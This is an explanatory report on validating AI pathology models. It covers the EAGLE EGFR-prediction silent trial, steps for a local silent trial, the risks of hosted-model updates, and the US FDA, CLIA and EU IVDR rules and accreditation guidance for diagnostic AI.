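Patients whose lung adenocarcinoma has an EGFR mutation should usually start with a drug that targets it, so doctors try to check for the mutation before starting treatment. Sequencing gives the most complete results but takes two to three weeks. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York therefore also runs a rapid genetic test, which takes about two days but uses up tissue that sequencing needs. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tests in 1,685 patients and found that the rapid test had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 99.3%.

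They built EAGLE to predict the mutation from the routine slide, so that some patients could skip the rapid test. They started from the image-only encoder Prov-GigaPath, added an attention network and a classifier, and trained all three together on 5,174 of the hospital's slides, using sequencing results as labels. This full fine-tuning, with an encoder of 1.1 billion weights, took about nine hours on 24 data-centre GPUs. The finished model takes about a minute per slide on one consumer GPU.

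### Accuracy from the archive to live cases

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) at each stage.

| Stage | Images | All samples | Primary tumours | Metastases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 1,742 | 0.847 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| External tests | 1,484 | 0.870 | Not given | Not given |
| Pretrial cases, for setting cut-offs | 765 | 0.853 | 0.896 | 0.760 |
| Silent trial, May to August 2024 | 197 | Not given | 0.890 | Not included |

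The external images come from only about 950 different slides, because two hospitals scanned theirs on more than one machine. The AUC ranged from 0.772 on 95 slides from Gothenburg to 0.884 on one scanner's images from Mount Sinai in New York. The Gothenburg sample is small, but a new hospital still shouldn't assume it would get the average AUC.

EAGLE did much worse on metastases than on primary tumours, and worst on bone metastases (0.71). Campanella and colleagues therefore restricted the trial analysis to primary tumours. They could decide this before the trial because they had broken down the earlier results by sample type.

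### How many rapid tests EAGLE could save

EAGLE gives each slide a score from 0 to 1, and the proposed workflow uses two cut-offs. Patients who score below the lower cut-off count as negative, those who score above the upper one count as positive, and both groups skip the rapid test. Everyone in between has the test as usual. The researchers used the pretrial cases to choose three pairs of cut-offs, then applied them unchanged in the silent trial.

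| Cut-offs | Tests saved, pretrial | Tests saved, silent trial | Negative results that were right | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 25.0% | 17.8% (35 of 197) | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 38.9% | 37.1% (73 of 197) | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 43.3% | 43.1% (85 of 197) | 96.3% | 98.4% |

The last two columns describe the whole workflow in the silent trial, including the rapid tests that patients in the middle group still had, so they do not show how accurate EAGLE would be alone. For comparison, 95.4% of the rapid test's negative results and 98.8% of its positive results were correct in the earlier 1,685 patients.

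Campanella and colleagues conclude that the assisted workflow is no worse than the rapid test. The evidence is encouraging but doesn't firmly establish this. With the loosest cut-offs, the 95% confidence interval for correct negative results runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the workflow's true figure could be slightly below the rapid test's 95.4%. The published intervals for positive results can't be right, because they repeat the intervals for negative results and give an upper limit of 99.3% for an estimate of 100%.

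Patients with a positive prediction would still need sequencing before starting treatment, because EAGLE doesn't identify which EGFR mutation a tumour has, and different mutations need different drugs.

### What the live trial could show

None of the trial's slides existed when the researchers finished the model, so the slides could not have influenced its training or the cut-offs. Researchers can approximate this by setting aside archived slides, but they still choose which slides to include and usually know the results exist.

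The trial also tested the steps around the model. Every hour, one program looked for newly scanned slides and another for lung cancer cases with an order for genetic testing. When a slide matched a case, the system sent the slide to the model. The median time from registration of the genetic test to EAGLE's result was 44 minutes, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. Computing took about one of those 44 minutes, and that is the only part of the wait that a test on stored slides can measure.

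With the strictest cut-offs, EAGLE also saved fewer rapid tests on live cases than the pretrial cases had suggested, 17.8% instead of 25.0%. Chance could explain some of that drop, but a laboratory that had budgeted for 25% would have had to run more rapid tests than it planned.

In live cases, some of EAGLE's false positives had mutations in other genes with related effects, such as ERBB2. EAGLE also gave low scores to some mutated samples that were mostly blood or lacked intact tumour tissue. A laboratory could send such samples straight to the rapid test.

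The trial took place at the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so it did not test live performance at a new site. It also could not show whether patients benefit, because nobody acted on the predictions. Campanella and colleagues say that showing a benefit would require a trial in which doctors use the results.

### No comparable trial of an unadapted model

A search up to early December 2026 found no silent or other prospective trial of an unadapted vision-language model on live pathology cases. The evidence for pathology foundation models in general is also mainly retrospective, according to *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review from October 2026. According to the summary on Syfrah, the registered study NCT07157618 was set up to build a prospectively validated model that covers many diseases because none exists.

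The kidney study by Jain and colleagues comes closest to a field test. It used unadapted Qwen3-VL to outline tissue on difficult slides from another country. The average Dice score ranged from 0.715 to 0.840 across the six hospital sites. But the researchers had selected the slides in advance, and the task was not diagnostic.

Prospective evidence exists for software that reads prostate biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) describes a study at several British hospitals in which pathologists saw the software's output. When they used it as a second reader, they changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and five of those changes could have affected treatment. An unadapted model would need a silent trial before anyone could justify a study like this one.

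### A validation at one hospital

Laboratories usually begin with archived cases. Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch tested Ibex's prostate software before using it. A pathologist chose 318 slides, 104 of them with cancer, and included small tumours, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer. The software rated 91% of the cancer slides as high probability and the rest as medium. It rated two of the 214 benign slides as high.

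The hospital reported a sensitivity of 100% when both medium and high ratings counted as positive, but it calculated its specificity of 99% by counting only high ratings. At that higher cut-off, sensitivity was 91%. Specificity at the medium cut-off can't be calculated because the article doesn't give the number of benign slides the software rated medium. If the 104 cancers came from different patients, finding them all at this cut-off would support a miss rate below 3%.

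This was a reasonable test for a tool that pathologists use alongside their own full review. A laboratory that wants to use an unadapted model, or to rely more heavily on software, should follow such a test with a silent trial.

### Steps of a local trial

1. **Write the protocol first.** It should state the intended use, the main measure, the pass mark and the number of cases. The laboratory should also ask its ethics committee for approval. In EAGLE's case, the committees waived patient consent.
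2. **Freeze the whole system.** For a chat model, this means the exact version, the full prompt, the patch size and magnification, the rule for choosing patches, the reasoning setting and the program that reads the answer. For a contrastive model, it means the weights, the class phrases, the pooling rule and the cut-off. Changing any of these starts a new trial.
3. **Take every eligible case in order.** Staff who pick cases tend to leave out poor scans and confusing diagnoses. The eligibility rule should use only information available before the diagnosis, such as "all prostate biopsies scanned on scanner 2".
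4. **Keep the output hidden until sign-out.** If pathologists see it earlier, their diagnosis is no longer an independent comparison.
5. **Log every failure.** Failures include missing scans, timeouts, refusals and answers that the program can't read. Suppose a trial has 200 cancers, the system fails on ten and flags 180 of the others. Its sensitivity is 94.7% without the failures but 90% with them, and the second figure is the one that matters.
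6. **Compare each answer with the signed-out diagnosis.** Pathologists who don't know which answer came from the model should review the disagreements. They should also review a random sample of the agreements. If they review only disagreements, they can correct the reference in the model's favour but will never find the cases that both got wrong.
7. **Follow the stopping rules.** The laboratory should stop if the model makes an error that the protocol lists as disqualifying, if failures exceed a set limit, or if the model can no longer pass.

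Under the last rule, a trial aiming to show a miss rate below 5% can stop at the fifth miss, because the earlier example allowed no more than four misses in 181 cancers. It should not stop early just because the results look good. If 10% of patients have cancer, reaching 181 cancers takes about 1,810 patients, or about nine weeks at 40 eligible patients per working day.

A silent trial can also uncover a cancer that the pathologist missed. The protocol should name someone to review such cases soon after sign-out and correct the report if necessary. Waiting until the end of the trial could delay a patient's treatment by months.

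### When a hosted model changes without notice

Many chat models run on the developer's computers, where the developer can update them. The sensitivity and specificity from a trial apply only to the version tested. If the developer later replaces that version, the laboratory has no trial evidence for the new one, even if the name and screen look the same.

A newer version can be better overall and still be worse at the laboratory's task, as GPT-5 was on blood cells. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* compares the new model with the first 4-billion-parameter version. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 76.8% on eye photographs and barely changed on pathology multiple-choice questions (69.8% to 70.0%), but the score on one set of questions about medical images fell from 72.3 to 59.8. Google had also revised the prompts, so the new model may not account for the whole drop. Even an update that leaves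 overall accuracy unchanged can shift the model's scores and make the old cut-off wrong.

The safest option is to run an open model on the laboratory's own hardware, because its weights change only when the laboratory changes them. If the model has to be hosted externally, the contract should fix the version and require notice before any change. The laboratory should also plan to repeat its validation when the developer withdraws that version.

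A set of stored control slides can reveal an unannounced change. Albert reports that the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on one AI tool that measures stains, and checks that tool and others every month. If an update changes 2% of answers, a set of 50 slides has a 36% chance of showing no change, and the laboratory would need about 150 slides to lower that chance to 5%. With a chat model, the laboratory also has to know how much the answers vary between identical runs.

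### When slide software is a medical device in the United States

The FDA regulates software according to its intended use. Software that helps diagnose an individual patient is generally a medical device, while software that only stores or transfers images generally is not. US law exempts some decision-support software, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA updated its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, and *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* (Carey) describes the update as a possible opening for language models. A program that works only from a pathologist's written findings might benefit, but one that analyses the slide image would still be a device.

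A company that sells a general-purpose model such as GPT for diagnosing biopsies is selling a medical device and has to get it authorised. The same model is not a medical device merely because users can give it images of slides.

21 CFR 864.3750 puts software that assists pathologists in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rule's special controls require much more than comparing readers with and without the software. The requirements in the left column come from the eCFR.

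| What the maker must provide | Difficulty for an unadapted chat model |
|---|---|
| A label naming the specimen type, inputs, outputs and users | The model accepts any tissue and any question |
| A description of the data used to train, tune and test the software | The device maker may not know what a hosted model learned from |
| Training data that reflect differences in tissue processing, patients and sites | The device maker can't add cases to another company's training data |
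| A study of how results vary between repeated runs, operators, scanners and sites | Answers may differ even when the image and question are identical |
| A description of situations in which the software may fail | Failures may depend on wording that nobody has tested |

A developer could avoid some of these problems by limiting the model to one tissue, one question and a fixed prompt. The product would then be narrow, like the devices the FDA has already authorised, but documenting the underlying model would still be difficult.

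Later devices of the same type can use the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA limits this process to products with the same intended use, so a chat model that answers open questions about any tissue would probably not qualify.

### Tests that a laboratory develops itself

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025. The court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). On 19 September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

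CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab-Developed Tests as Medical Devices* describes the result as a return to enforcement discretion, under which the FDA generally didn't enforce its device rules for these tests. A US laboratory may therefore be able to offer a test based on its own fine-tuned model without FDA authorisation. Despite the ruling, the device rules still apply to companies that sell diagnostic software to laboratories. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a laboratory builds a test around outside software, so a laboratory planning this should take legal advice.

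The laboratory still has to meet the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules for clinical laboratories. For a test it develops or modifies, it must itself establish accuracy, precision and other performance characteristics. States can add requirements. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), laboratories must validate whole-slide imaging, and the laboratory director must approve the validation.

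### What the College of American Pathologists expects

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits many US laboratories, expects them to do a full local validation even of software they buy that the FDA has authorised, as Albert reports. CAP had no finished guideline on AI in December 2025, but its AI committee planned to submit a guide to a journal in 2026. An earlier CAP paper made 15 recommendations for evaluating these models, including continued monitoring once they are in use.

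CAP Today's *Pathology and AI* (2026) reports that CAP also stressed the role of local pathologists in evaluating AI when it wrote to Congress in February 2026. CAP's statement said that AI tools make predictions, while pathologists make diagnoses.

The Digital Pathology Association gives more detailed advice. Its *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues) advises laboratories to validate the scanner separately from the algorithm, and to validate the algorithm for every scanner they will use. It allows a laboratory to extend its results to a second scanner through a study of agreement between the two. Allerton (2026) reports in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanners.

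### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarises its 26 questions. The FDA took comments on them until 19 October. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not change the rules.

The FDA proposes testing these devices on standard benchmarks first and then confirming the results in clinical settings. It lists five ways to confirm them, from a study of past cases up to a prospective trial. The second is a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. Riskier uses would need stronger evidence.

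The tests would apply to the finished device, not the model inside it, so a developer's general benchmark scores would not be enough. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks how device makers should detect and respond to another company's updates to the model. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the FDA reviews them with the original application. Such a plan is a poor fit for updates that arrive without notice, because the maker has to anticipate the changes.

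### Rules in the European Union

In the EU, diagnostic software comes under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which sorts products into four risk classes from A to D. Software for diagnosing cancer generally falls into class C, the second highest. Before selling it, the maker must get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the evidence, and then add a CE mark. The maker must also keep monitoring how the product performs.

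A CE mark alone doesn't prove that a notified body has examined the software. The previous law let manufacturers certify many products themselves, and some of these may stay on sale during a transition period. A laboratory should ask for the IVDR certificate and check that its tissue, scanner and task are covered by the stated use.

Hospitals can make and use their own diagnostic software without a CE mark if they use it only within the same institution, work under a suitable quality system, and document the software's performance and safety. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model could use this route, but it could not supply the model to other hospitals as a product.

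The EU's AI Act separately requires, among other things, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, including diagnostic devices. The IVDR still applies during the delay.

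### PathChat DX and the search for an authorised chat model

PathChat DX is a commercial version of the pathology chat model PathChat. In January 2025 its developer, Modella AI, announced that the FDA had given it a breakthrough device designation. The designation brings priority review and more contact with the agency while the company gathers evidence. It does not permit clinical use, and Modella AI said in the announcement that it implies neither clearance nor approval.

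AstraZeneca bought Modella AI in January 2026 to use its models in cancer research and drug development (Goodpaster, 2026, *Modella AI Announces Acquisition by AstraZeneca*). By early December 2026, there was no sign that the FDA had authorised PathChat DX. The stated plans concern AstraZeneca's own research more than hospital diagnosis, though the purchase doesn't rule out a later application.

The same search found no authorised pathology chat model or zero-shot diagnostic system in any country. This result is more reliable for the United States, where the FDA publishes its decisions, than for countries whose records are harder to search. Pathology has few authorised AI products of any kind. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports nine pathology devices among the 1,430 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025.

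The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device that uses a large language model to help adults manage their insulin (Innolitics, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. The clearance therefore provides little support for a model that forms its own diagnosis from an image.

Products more similar to PathChat DX are also at the designation stage. PathAI (2026) announced a breakthrough designation for software that analyses skin biopsies but still labels the software for research use only. In radiology, a vision-language model for chest X-rays received a designation in 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*).

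### What MedGemma's developers say about using it unadapted

The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* states that the model is "not meant to be deployed without the necessary clinical fine-tuning", although Google calls the model's performance without further training "highly promising".

That limit still applies to the new version, despite its large improvement on whole slides. The report's summary describes a 47% gain in macro F1, but its results table shows a rise from 2.2 to 49.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the model's text shares with the original pathology report, not whether the diagnosis is right. The test slides also came from the same internal collection as the training slides, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital. A laboratory that used MedGemma without adapting it would go against its developers' advice and would have to produce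 the missing clinical evidence itself.
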